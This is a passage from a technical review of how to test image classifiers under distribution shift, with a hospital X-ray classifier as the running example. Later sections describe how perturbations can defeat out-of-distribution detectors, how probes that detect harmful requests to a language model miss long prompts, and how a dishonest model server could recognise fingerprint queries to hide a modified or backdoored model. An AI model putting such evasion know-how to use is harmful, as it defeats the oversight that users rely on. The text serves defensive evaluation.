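Some models changed rank sharply even though the overall correlation was strong. One fell from 22nd place to 57th, mainly because its resistance collapsed on noisy images. It lost 46 points under one kind of noise, compared with 9 for the average model. Another rose from 70th to 3rd because of its results on unfamiliar attacks. On new data with the familiar attack, it scored 32.4%, while the model that fell to 57th scored 35.1%. A tester concerned with a change of site should therefore look up the result for new data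 alone, since a model can rank high overall for other reasons.

None of this shows that resistance to attack predicts ordinary accuracy on new data. Li and colleagues tested that too, and found no evident correlation on CIFAR-10 and a weak one on ImageNet. Four of their CIFAR-10 models illustrate the pattern (the shifted data here are half natural shifts and half corruptions, by weight):

| Model | Accuracy under attack, original data | Ordinary accuracy, original data | Ordinary accuracy, shifted data |
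|---|---|---|---|
| BDM (larger version) | 70.7% | 93.2% | 76.0% |
| DDPM | 66.2% | 88.7% | 70.6% |
| DyART | 64.7% | 93.6% | 77.2% |
| RST | 59.8% | 89.6% | 71.5% |

The order in the last column matches the third column exactly, but not the second. DyART has the best accuracy on shifted data, although two of the others resist attack better.

PLAT and CARD-Deck, two models designed for corrupted images, have an even wider gap between accuracy under attack and accuracy on shifted data. They scored 0.1% and 1.0% under attack, so an attack test would have ranked them last. On shifted data without an attack, they scored 80.3% and 83.5%, higher than any of the leading adversarially trained models that Li and colleagues list. Half of that score comes from the kind of corruption these models were built for, so their lead on unmodified photographs may be smaller.

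### Why adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

Attack resistance may fail to carry over to naturally shifted data because adversarial training can push a model towards spurious features, which correlate with the right answer in the training data but do not determine it. For Zech and colleagues' pneumonia classifier, signs of which hospital had taken the scan were a spurious feature, since one hospital had far more pneumonia. Features that determine the answer, such as the appearance of the lungs, are called core features.

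*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) explains the mechanism with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its features. A perturbation with ℓp norm at most ε can shift that score by at most ε‖θ‖q, where θ is the list of weights and 1/p + 1/q = 1. Adversarial training therefore favours weights with a small ‖θ‖q.

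Suppose a core feature and a spurious one are equally large and, in the training data, almost equally informative. The model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature alone, or 0.5 on each. The attacker can then shift the score by at most:

| Norm of the attack | Core feature only | Weight shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ε | 0.5ε |
| ℓ2 | ε | 0.71ε |
| ℓ∞ | ε | ε |

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, splitting the weight between two features helps because the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between them. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can change both features by the full amount, so splitting the weight brings no advantage unless the spurious feature takes larger values. If its values are three times as large, a weight of 0.17 has the same influence as 0.5 did before, and the largest possible shift under ℓ∞ falls to 0.67ε, so the model again gains by using the spurious feature.

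An adversarially trained model that relies on a spurious feature will resist attack better as long as that feature still correlates with the correct label. On data where the correlation is broken, its accuracy falls further than that of a model that uses only the core feature.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained networks, covering two sizes of ResNet, two norms and five perturbation budgets. One experiment replaced each object's background with one from another picture of the same class or with one chosen at random. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions shows how much a model depends on backgrounds that suit the object. This difference was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten ℓ2 models, but for only five of the ten ℓ∞ models. The ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds stopped matching,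 compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Another experiment trained models on pictures of land birds and water birds, 95% of them on the matching background. Placing birds on the wrong background reduced accuracy more for all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models than for ordinary models. The evidence of harm is therefore strong for ℓ2 training but much weaker for ℓ∞ training.

Moayeri and colleagues also compared results on ImageNet-C, where corruption affects both object and background, with results on ObjectNet, where the surroundings change. Adversarially trained models kept about the same fraction of their standard accuracy as ordinary models on ImageNet-C, but a smaller fraction on ObjectNet. This fits the explanation, but comparing fractions only roughly accounts for differences in standard accuracy. On the line used for models A and B, an ordinary model with 90% standard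 accuracy would keep 89% of it under shift, while one with 60% would keep only 74%. The background experiments are better evidence because they change one thing at a time.

Their most troubling experiment for a tester used tinted CIFAR-10 images. They gave most images in five of the classes a slight red tint and most images in the other five a slight green one, so the tint partly predicted the class. The stronger this link was, the better the trained model did under attack on test images with the same tints, which means a spurious feature had improved its score. If a hospital's test scans contain the same markings as its training scans, a good result under attack may partly reflect reliance on those markings.

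Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when ℓ∞ perturbations reduce rather than increase reliance on a spurious feature. They considered two classes and two features. The core feature always matched the class, while the spurious feature matched it in a share ζ of the training cases. They trained one linear classifier on clean data, used it to perturb the data, and trained a second classifier on the result. They then compared the two classifiers on data where the spurious feature was uninformative.

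The perturbations helped when the spurious link was only moderate. They also helped when the link was very strong, provided the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one did. They did harm when the link was strong and the spurious feature separated the classes more clearly. ℓ2 perturbations generally did harm or made little difference.

An ℓ∞ perturbation causes a larger proportional loss in whichever feature has the weaker average link to the class. Suppose the core feature always matches the class, the spurious feature matches it in 70% of cases, and each averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other when it matches. The spurious feature's average link to the class is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A perturbation of 0.1 against the class weakens the core feature from 1 to 0.9, a loss of 10%, and the spurious feature from 0.4 to 0.3, a loss of 25%, so the second classifier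 has reason to use the spurious feature less. If the spurious feature instead averages 2 and matches in 95% of cases, its link falls only from 1.8 to 1.7, or 6%, while the core feature still loses 10%. An ℓ2 perturbation changes each feature in proportion to the weight the first classifier gives it, so it does most damage to whichever feature that classifier relied on.

Wang and colleagues confirmed their results for standard adversarial training only with linear classifiers and artificial data. They point out that nobody has a good way to measure how clearly each feature separates the classes in real images. A tester therefore can't yet use this theory to predict whether adversarial training has made a particular X-ray classifier better or worse at a second hospital.

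### Beyond ImageNet

Results on ImageNet's shifted test sets may follow more regular patterns than results on other datasets. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned nine types of network pretrained on ImageNet on other image datasets, producing more than 31,000 models. They tested these models on 172 pairs of datasets, each containing one dataset similar to the fine-tuning data and one naturally shifted from it.

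On some pairs, shifted accuracy rose steadily with ordinary accuracy, as Taori and colleagues had found. On others, models with nearly identical ordinary accuracy, often close to 100%, differed widely on the shifted data. Some pairs showed no clear pattern, and on some every model failed after the shift. Effective robustness depends on β, so it has little meaning where ordinary models don't follow a common trend. A tester should plot the ordinary models first to check whether they do.

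Wenzel and colleagues found no pair of original and shifted datasets in which higher accuracy on the original data went with systematically lower accuracy on the shifted data. Of the metrics they measured on the original kind of data, accuracy was the best single predictor of accuracy under shift.

They then tested whether other measures helped predict shifted accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy already predicted. For each pair, they fitted a line that predicted shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy, then checked whether another measure could predict each model's distance from the line. Accuracy under attack added little or nothing. Accuracy on corrupted images had looked like a strong predictor, but most of its value disappeared once ordinary accuracy was taken into account. Accuracy on a different naturally shifted dataset for the same task added the most.

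Their networks covered many tasks but had not undergone adversarial training, so the study can't show how unusually resistant models behave. Taori and colleagues included such models, though on only one task, which makes the agreement between the two studies more convincing.

Wenzel and colleagues found two uses for attack results. Accuracy under attack closely tracked accuracy on artificially corrupted images, so it is informative for testers who expect corruption. Models that resisted attack on the original data also generally resisted it on shifted data. Li and colleagues later found the same for adversarially trained models.

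Results on corrupted images were more informative when models trained on artificial pictures, such as sketches and clip art, were tested on photographs than when the shift ran the other way. A correlation measured in one direction therefore may not hold in the other.

### Vision-language and language models

Nobody seems to have recalculated these correlations for the vision-language or language models of 2025 and 2026. Newer studies compare only a few models or training methods, so they can reveal a mismatch between attack resistance and natural robustness but can't establish how well the first generally predicts the second.

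The closest study is *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, April 2026), which compares 22 vision-language models. They include several versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and six "robust CLIP" models that had received extra adversarial training. On ImageNet-A, robust CLIP averaged 34.2% accuracy, lower than ordinary CLIP. It also did worse on photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, such as a cat labelled "dog", averaging 31.6%. SigLIP2, a newer model without adversarial training, did best overall.

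Jia and colleagues conclude that adversarial training for artificial perturbations generalises poorly to natural difficulties. Their figures fit the older results, but they did not calculate effective robustness. If the extra training also lowered robust CLIP's ordinary accuracy, some of its losses would be expected. They describe its ordinary ImageNet accuracy as comparable, but elsewhere mention worse performance on standard benchmarks.

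The way robust CLIP was trained may be the cause. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that brief adversarial training of a finished CLIP model greatly reduces its accuracy on unaltered images. Training on adversarial images from the start preserved CLIP's ability to handle new tasks and made it much more resistant to attack. A poor result for one adversarially trained model therefore doesn't show that all such models would do poorly.

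For language models, the most direct evidence is older and limited. Yang, Tab and colleagues compared results on adversarial and out-of-distribution benchmarks in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024). They found no clear correlation for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, a negative one for the 13-billion version and a positive one for Mixtral. Because the relation differed across all three models, a tester has no basis for assuming any particular relation in a current model.

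Repeating Taori and colleagues' study on current models would be difficult, because calculating β requires a group of ordinary models trained on the same data. Companies train their models on different and mostly undisclosed datasets. Taori and colleagues already had this problem with models trained on a billion Instagram images. These models did very well on ImageNet-R, but it may not have been much of a shift for them, because the researchers could not find out how many drawings and paintings the Instagram images included.

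### When a perturbation result can stand in

Perturbation results may replace out-of-distribution evaluation only if the perturbation closely reproduces the change expected in use and such results have already predicted accuracy on real examples of that change better than ordinary accuracy did. The worst-frame video tests come closest to meeting both conditions, but their attack scores predicted effective robustness and did not predict which model would get the most frames right.

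To check the second condition, a tester needs a group of models with results on ordinary data, perturbed data and real shifted data:

1. Plot shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy and see whether the models follow a line.
2. Measure how far each model lies above or below that line.
3. Do the same with perturbed accuracy in place of shifted accuracy.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of distances.

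Ten models are too few to reliably estimate the correlation between perturbation results and accuracy on naturally shifted data. If the measured correlation is 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86. With 50 models, the range narrows to roughly 0.26 to 0.68.

A hospital approving one classifier will rarely have 50 models to compare, but it can more simply test the classifier on randomly chosen, labelled scans from the new site. If the classifier reads 85% of 200 such scans correctly, its accuracy there is known to within about 5 percentage points. To estimate how many pneumonia cases the classifier misses, the hospital needs a larger sample or one with extra pneumonia scans. If the new site can't supply labelled scans yet, Wenzel and colleagues' results suggest that labelled scans from another outside hospital are the best substitute. Until it has labelled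 scans from either source, the hospital should report results on perturbed scans as results on those perturbations, and record the classifier's accuracy at the new site as unknown.

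## Estimating errors on unlabelled data after deployment

If the hospital puts the classifier into use, scans will arrive every day, but confirmed diagnoses will come weeks later or never. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that banks have the same difficulty, because a loan default becomes known only months after the decision to lend.

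Without labels, staff can still try to compare new scans with the old ones and raise an alarm when they stop looking alike. They can also try to estimate the classifier's current accuracy, but that requires an assumption about what has changed as well as the comparison.

### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, designed one alarm for both adversarial examples and inputs from a different distribution. It uses a network's features, which are the numbers the network calculates from an input before choosing an answer. It works as follows:

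1. Run the labelled training images through the network and record the features f(x) of each.
2. Average the features within each class c to get a class centre, μ_c.
3. Measure how the features vary around their centres, alone and together. This gives one covariance matrix, Σ, shared by all classes.
4. For a new input, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre, D(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).
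5. Flag the input if D(x) is above a threshold, commonly set so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass.

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to differences in features that normally vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A scan 2 units from the centre in only the first feature has D = 2²/4 = 1, while a scan 2 units away in only the second has D = 2²/0.25 = 16.

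Lee and colleagues also combined distances from several layers of the network and changed each input slightly to reduce its distance, the reverse of an adversarial attack. For a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, the basic detector flagged 54.5% of images from a house-number dataset, and the detector with both additions flagged 96.4%.

They had tuned that detector on 1,000 of the house-number images, but a hospital rarely has examples of a shift it hasn't met yet. When they tuned on adversarial examples instead, detection fell from 96.4% to 75.8% for the CIFAR-10 classifier and from 91.9% to 41.9% for a CIFAR-100 classifier. On another set of foreign images, detection for the CIFAR-10 classifier fell by less than one percentage point. Adversarial examples can therefore sometimes replace examples of the real shift, but the tester can't tell in advance when they will.

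### What a flag is worth

A threshold that passes 95% of ordinary inputs flags the other 5% by construction. Suppose the hospital takes 10,000 scans a month, 100 of them on a new machine, and the detector flags 96% of those 100. Suppose also that the classifier misreads 5% of scans from the old machines, whether flagged or not, and 20% from the new one:

| | Flagged | Flagged and misread | Passed | Passed and misread |
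|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machines (9,900) | 495 | 25 | 9,405 | 470 |
| New machine (100) | 96 | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 591 | 44 | 9,409 | 471 |

Only 16% of the flagged scans come from the new machine, and the classifier reads 93% of the flagged scans correctly. Of the classifier's 515 errors, 471 are in scans that the detector did not flag. The detector would do better if unusual scans from the old machines were also harder to read, but it would still miss most ordinary errors.

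The monthly total is more informative than any single flag. With no new machine, the hospital would expect 500 flags, give or take about 43, so 591 would be clear evidence of a change if the 5% rate were exact. But that rate is an estimate. If staff set the threshold using 2,000 scans, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 6%, or 400 to 600 flags a month, and 591 would not stand out. They should set the threshold on far more scans, or compare each month's total with earlier months.

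Even a real change in the inputs may be harmless. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that tests for changed inputs can be too sensitive because they ignore the model's performance. Leest and colleagues similarly note that the size of a change may not match its effect: losing a whole group of data columns may hardly affect a model, while a short delay in updating one column may do serious damage.

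Detectors also miss harmful changes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Every prediction was bound to be wrong because the network had no dog class, yet the Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. Similarly, a disease missing from the training scans may produce features that resemble those of ordinary pneumonia.

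Li, Lu and colleagues found that, for ImageNet networks, measuring distance only along the most useful feature directions raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average. Choosing those directions required examples of the foreign images, and the best directions for one foreign set worked badly on others. Larger models and more data did not remove the underlying problem.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method designed to raise alarms only for harmful shifts. D3M gives the model a final layer from which a monitor can draw many slightly different versions of the model. For each batch of familiar data, the monitor records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main model. It raises an alarm when the highest disagreement rate on a live batch exceeds nearly all the recorded rates.

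Nguyen and colleagues report few false alarms when a shift was harmless, on data that included hospital records. Their proof that the method separates harmful from harmless shifts depends on assumptions about the shift, and the monitor can't check those assumptions. The special layer also has to be part of the model's training, so a hospital couldn't simply add it to a classifier it had bought.

### When the detector fails

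*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) showed that small perturbations can move an image across the detector's boundary in either direction. The network was a large vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the out-of-distribution images. One perturbation raised the distance of a CIFAR-100 picture of a crab from about 1,000 to about 2,800, which is typical of out-of-distribution images. Another lowered the distance of a CIFAR-10 aeroplane from about 2,800 to 600.

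Changing each brightness value by at most one step in 255 cut the AUC on 128 foreign images from 98.0% to 41.3%. An AUC below 50% means the altered foreign images usually scored as more ordinary than real ordinary ones. An attacker could therefore hide foreign inputs or flood the staff with false alarms.

A variant called relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, kept an AUC of 71.8%, and averaging it over two networks kept 78.6%. The variant helped much less when the foreign images were house numbers, and its AUC fell to 43.2%.

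The attack's success also depended on image size. Fort had enlarged the photographs from 32 to 384 pixels a side before perturbing them. When the perturbation was made at the original size, the standard detector's AUC fell only to 93.1%, so an attacker who can submit only small images is much more limited.

Detectors can also fail without an attack, when their inputs shift. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, could detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One probe trained on short prompts missed 10.0% of short harmful prompts but 87.9% of very long ones. It raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts, so monitoring only the number of alarms would not have revealed the problem. Testers therefore need to check a detector on known bad cases in each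 new kind of input.

### Why unlabelled inputs don't determine accuracy

Estimating accuracy is harder than raising an alarm. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift, because the same unlabelled inputs can be consistent with several sets of labels, each giving the model a different accuracy.

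Suppose a classifier answers "pneumonia" whenever a scan shows a shadow. At the first hospital, 20 of every 100 patients have pneumonia. Shadows appear in 16 of those 20 and in 8 of the 80 others, so the classifier is wrong for 12 patients and its accuracy is 88%. At the second hospital, 45 scans in every 100 show a shadow. The staff know nothing else, and at least three explanations fit:

| What changed | Accuracy at the second hospital |
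|---|---|
| Half the patients have pneumonia, which looks the same as before (label shift) | 85% |
| More patients have shadows, and a shadow is as likely to mean pneumonia as before (covariate shift) | 82% |
| The pneumonia rate is still 20%, but the scanner adds shadows to healthy lungs | 67% |

Leest and colleagues measured how much a wrong assumption about the shift worsens error estimates. They compared two estimators on a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones, which is right if the customers have changed. Optimal transport pairs each new case with an old one and uses the old case's label, which is right if only the way the data is recorded has changed.

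They simulated a fall in customers' activity, a fault that set the recorded activity of half the customers to zero, and both together. The table shows the average error of each estimate of the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms:

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
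| Recording of the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both had changed, assuming the score had not changed was more accurate than either estimator. Leest and colleagues propose keeping records of faults in the data system and reproducing those faults, along with any change in the customers, in old labelled data. This generally improved the estimates in their tests with simulated faults. A hospital could similarly log each scanner's model and settings so staff can tell a new machine from a new group of patients.

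### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues' own estimator, average thresholded confidence (ATC), needs only the model's probabilities. The tester sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old labelled cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. If the classifier reads 850 of 1,000 old scans correctly, the tester chooses a threshold that 850 of them exceed. If 780 of 1,000 new scans exceed the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 78%. Those 780 scans are not necessarily the ones the classifier reads correctly.

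An entropy-based version, used after recalibrating the model's probabilities on old data, gave estimates that were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on natural shifts of ImageNet and 4.9 points on corrupted images. The estimates were off by much more, from 6.6 to 18.3 points across four datasets, when familiar classes contained unfamiliar kinds of object, such as new breeds in a "dog" class. A hospital whose patients have a form of pneumonia missing from the training data would face a similar problem.

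*Aries*, by Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), sorts inputs by their estimated distance from the boundary between two answers. It assumes that accuracy at each distance is the same on new data as on old. Its accuracy estimates were off by only 0.03 to 2.60 points, but all the new data were altered copies of the old test images, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method handles natural shifts.

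*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 measures, including ATC. Those based only on confidence did well on CIFAR-10 and on corrupted ImageNet images, but worse for some networks on bird photographs and on images with simulated three-dimensional changes. Measures that also took into account how evenly the predictions were spread over the classes generally did best. A model that confidently puts nearly every image in one class has probably failed, and average confidence alone would not reveal the failure.

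That reasoning fails when nearly every case belongs to one class, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that severe imbalance can limit these measures. Only about 1% of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia, so a good classifier's predictions there would look much like those of a failed one. Deng and colleagues also judged the measures by how closely they track accuracy across datasets. To convert a measure into a percentage accuracy, a tester still needs some datasets with known accuracy.

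*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a separate model to predict accuracy from a description of the shift. The model learns from many labelled datasets, then adapts to a new classifier with a few more labelled examples. This reduces the need for labels but doesn't remove it, and the new shift has to resemble earlier ones.

### Estimating accuracy from adversarial disagreement

Lee, Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation*, turned an attack into an accuracy estimate. Their method uses only the model and the new unlabelled images:

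1. Copy the model and adapt the copy to the new images. The final layer stays fixed. The rest learns to give confident answers that are spread over all the classes and agree between lightly and heavily altered versions of an image.
2. For each new image, search within an ℓ2 budget for the perturbation that most changes the copy's own output. This requires no right answer.
3. Give the original model the unaltered image and the copy the perturbed one.
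4. Count how often their answers differ. The share of disagreements is the estimated error rate of the original model.

Adapting the copy should correct some of the original's errors, and each corrected error appears as a disagreement between the two. But the copy keeps some of those errors, so the disagreement rate alone tends to underestimate the error rate. The perturbation adds disagreements on images near a decision boundary, where errors are more common. It may add too many or too few, so the estimate depends heavily on the perturbation budget. An improved version of the method gives a larger budget to images on which the copy is uncertain or disagrees with the original, and adjusts the budget for the number of classes and the spread of colours.

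Lee, Woo and colleagues tested 63 combinations of training data and new data, with ten models for each. Thirty-eight of the combinations used CIFAR images, mostly corrupted, and the rest involved changes such as moving from synthetic images to photographs. The improved version's estimates were off by 3.33 points on average, or 2.95 if each of the six groups of datasets counts equally. With a fixed budget, these averages were 5.15 and 4.86.

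The best competing method that needed the training data also averaged 3.33 points over the 63 combinations, and it did better than the adversarial method in three of the six groups. The adversarial method's main advantage is therefore that it works without the training data, which a hospital buying a classifier seldom has. When adapting the copy, it assumes that the new images are spread evenly over the classes. Lee, Woo and colleagues report that it also works when the classes are uneven, but a pneumonia rate of 1% is an extreme imbalance.

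ATC was not among the rivals, so the closest comparison uses figures from two separate studies:

| New data | ATC, average error | Adversarial disagreement, average error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 3.9 points | 3.1 points |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 4.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Digits from other sources | 3.5 points | 2.2 points |

The adversarial method looks better in every row, but the studies used different networks and somewhat different data. Both studies also tested a third method, which counts disagreements between two separately trained models. On corrupted CIFAR-10, this method's estimates were off by 6.6 points in the ATC study and 3.0 in the other. That 3.6-point gap is larger than any difference between ATC and the adversarial method in the table. Nobody seems to have compared ATC and the adversarial method directly on the large vision-language models of 2025 and 2026.

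The budget is also hard to set. On photographs of office equipment, leaving out the adjustment for the number of classes raised the average error from 2.5 to 4.4 points. The researchers could measure this increase because they had the correct labels, but a hospital without labels would have no sign that its budget was wrong.

### How far disagreement limits the error rate

If the adapted copy's error rate is known, its rate of disagreement with the original model bounds the original's error rate. Let d be the share of inputs on which the two disagree and e the copy's error rate. The original's error rate then lies between d − e and d + e. Lee, Woo and colleagues prove the upper limit, and the lower limit follows in the same way.

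Suppose the two models disagree on 22 of 100 scans without any perturbation, and the copy is wrong on 6:

- The original has the fewest errors if all 6 of the copy's errors are among the 22 disagreements and the original is right on those 6. It is then wrong on 16.
- It has the most errors if the copy is right on all 22 disagreements, and both models are wrong on 6 other scans. The original is then wrong on 28.

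The true error rate is therefore between 16% and 28% if the copy is wrong on 6% of the scans. But the copy's error rate is unknown without labels, and if it were 15%, the range would be 7% to 37%. When both models make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so counting disagreements can't detect it.

After adaptation from synthetic images to photographs, Lee, Woo and colleagues' copy was still wrong about 16% of the time, so the bound would leave a range about 32 points wide. Their estimates for that shift were nevertheless off by only 1.7 points on average. That accuracy was observed on a benchmark, and the bound doesn't guarantee it for another shift.

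Another approach is to train a second model to disagree with the original as much as possible on the new data while still agreeing with it on the old. If a thorough search for such a model finds little disagreement, the original's error rate on the new data is probably low. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) tested methods for training the second model by perturbing up to half of the new data to widen the gap between the resulting error bound and the true error. Its proposed method found the most disagreement in 87.5% of cases without perturbed data and in all cases when half the data were perturbed. These comparisons don't establish whether the method found the maximum possible disagreement.

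A hospital could label some new scans to measure the copy's error rate, but it could use the same labels to measure the original's error rate directly. Alarms and unlabelled estimates are therefore most useful for deciding when to pay for labels. When they suggest a change, staff should have doctors read a random sample of all recent scans. Sampling only flagged scans would be misleading because, in the example with the new machine, more than nine in ten of the errors were in scans the detector had passed.

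## Checking a served model for tampering and hidden triggers

With labels for recent scans, the hospital can measure its classifier's current accuracy. If accuracy has fallen, staff also need to know whether they are still using the model they approved. If a cloud company runs the classifier and returns an answer for each scan, it might be using a different model because of a mistake, a break-in or a wish to save money. The approved model might also have already contained a backdoor when the hospital approved it. Comparing the served model with the approved one can reveal a substitution, but not a backdoor that both share.

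Served models sometimes change by accident. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, report that bugs in Anthropic's servers degraded Claude's answers in 2025. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and nobody detected them for weeks. In the same year, rogue employees or bad updates altered the chatbot Grok's standing instructions on X three times.

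The hospital can't confirm which model the company is serving by asking for a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. A dishonest company could send the hash of the original file and serve another model, as He, Zhang and Lee (2018) point out in *VerIDeep*. The hospital therefore has to judge the model by its answers alone.

### Fingerprint queries

The simplest approach is to send some stored scans and compare the answers with those the approved model gave. Many modifications change very few answers, however. If a modification changes the answer to each scan with probability p, independently of the others, then n scans reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 99% chance of seeing at least one changed answer, the hospital needs

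n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

The hospital needs 228 scans if each ordinary scan has a 2% chance of changing, but only 10 if it can find inputs that change 40% of the time.

He, Zhang and Lee designed such inputs, which they call sensitive samples. If somebody changes the model's weights W by a small amount Δw, the output for an input x changes by roughly the gradient ∂f(W, x)/∂W multiplied by Δw. The owner can't know Δw in advance, so the method looks for the input that makes the gradient as large as possible:

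v = argmax over x of ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²,

where x has to be a valid image and stay close to a real one. The search follows gradients step by step, as an adversarial attack does. But an attack looks for an input that the model gets wrong, while this search looks for an input whose output depends heavily on the exact weights. The model's answer to it may well be right.

Some inputs can't reveal a change to a model's weights. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, and somebody raises one weight by 0.01. The score rises by 0.01 if that pixel is white (1) but stays the same if it is black (0). Similarly, when a neuron inside a network outputs zero, changing the weights applied to that output has no effect. He, Zhang and Lee therefore choose a set of queries that together activate as many neurons as possible. In a face-recognition network, they used ten queries to activate 3,296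 of the 4,096 neurons they considered.

The owner generates the queries from a local copy of the model, records the correct replies, and sends the queries to the served model later. The table shows how often at least one answer changed when the service returned only its top label:

| Modification | 1 query | 2 queries | 3 queries | 5 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
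| Traffic-sign model retrained to misread stop signs | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Weights compressed from 32 bits to 8 | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% | 99.1% |

Fewer than 10 queries were therefore enough to detect each modification in the table more than 99% of the time. Querying with two ordinary images detected the stop-sign modification only 10.6% of the time. There were no false alarms, because these networks always give the same output for the same input.

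He, Zhang and Lee got these percentages by repeatedly drawing queries from a pool of 100, and they list only one modified model for each row. The percentages therefore show that almost any draw would catch that model, not that the method would catch 99% of all modified models. He, Zhang and Lee also limited the search to the weights in the network's last layer, on the grounds that every known attack changed them.

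A changed answer doesn't show who changed the model or why, so the method can't distinguish tampering from an approved update. The owner therefore has to generate new queries after every update. The method also doesn't check the software that runs the model.

### Why sensitive queries are easier to recognise

Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that sensitivity has a cost. Let Δ be the average probability that a modification changes the answer to a fingerprint query, minus the same probability for an ordinary input. Some classifier can then separate fingerprint queries from ordinary inputs with a balanced accuracy of at least

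(1 + Δ) / 2.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on fingerprint queries and ordinary inputs, so guessing gives 50%. With flip probabilities of 40% and 2%, Δ is 0.38 and the bound is 69%. A dishonest company that recognises the queries can answer them with the original model and serve the modified one to everyone else.

Hoque and colleagues estimated Δ for five fingerprinting methods, using 270 modified image classifiers. It ranged from 0.059 to 0.423, which guarantees a balanced accuracy of 53% to 71%. Classifiers they trained to recognise fingerprint queries did far better, with an average AUC of at least 0.989 for each method when the company knew which one the owner was using. If the company in the example recognised 95% of the fingerprint queries, the chance of a changed answer per query would fall from 40% to 2%, because only the other 5% could reveal anything. In the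 tests, all five methods ended up needing more queries than ordinary images did. Making the queries harder to recognise also made them less sensitive or harder to generate.

The smallest Δ, 0.059, belonged to a method that, like He, Zhang and Lee's, targets the weights of the last layer. If ordinary inputs change 2% of the time, a Δ of 0.059 means that 7.9% of the fingerprint queries change. A 99% chance of detection then requires 56 queries, even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

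The choice of queries therefore depends on what the hospital fears. Fingerprint queries are an efficient way to catch a wrong version or an unannounced compression when nobody is trying to detect the test. Against a dishonest company, a few hundred ordinary scans are safer, and staff should draw a different selection from a large store each time. Even a few hundred scans will rarely catch a modification aimed at very few inputs. If it changes one answer in 1,000, the hospital needs 4,603 scans to have a 99% chance of detecting it.

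### Model equality testing

Language models need a different comparison because two replies from the same model often differ. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether two collections of replies, one from the service and one from a trusted copy of the model, could have come from the same distribution. For a closed model, the second collection can be the service's own earlier replies, which tests whether the service has changed since then.

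The test needs a measure of similarity between two replies, known as a string kernel. Theirs counts the positions at which the two replies have the same token (a word or piece of a word) or, when the service returns plain text, the same character. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

MMD = (average similarity within the reference replies) + (average similarity within the service's replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two collections),

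where the test compares only replies to the same prompt. Suppose two reference replies match at 12 positions on average, two replies from the service at 16, and one of each at 11. The statistic is 12 + 16 − 22 = 6. If both collections came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be near zero.

To check whether a statistic of 6 could be due to chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two collections and recalculates the statistic. If 10 of 1,000 shuffles give 6 or more, chance alone would produce such a result about 1% of the time.

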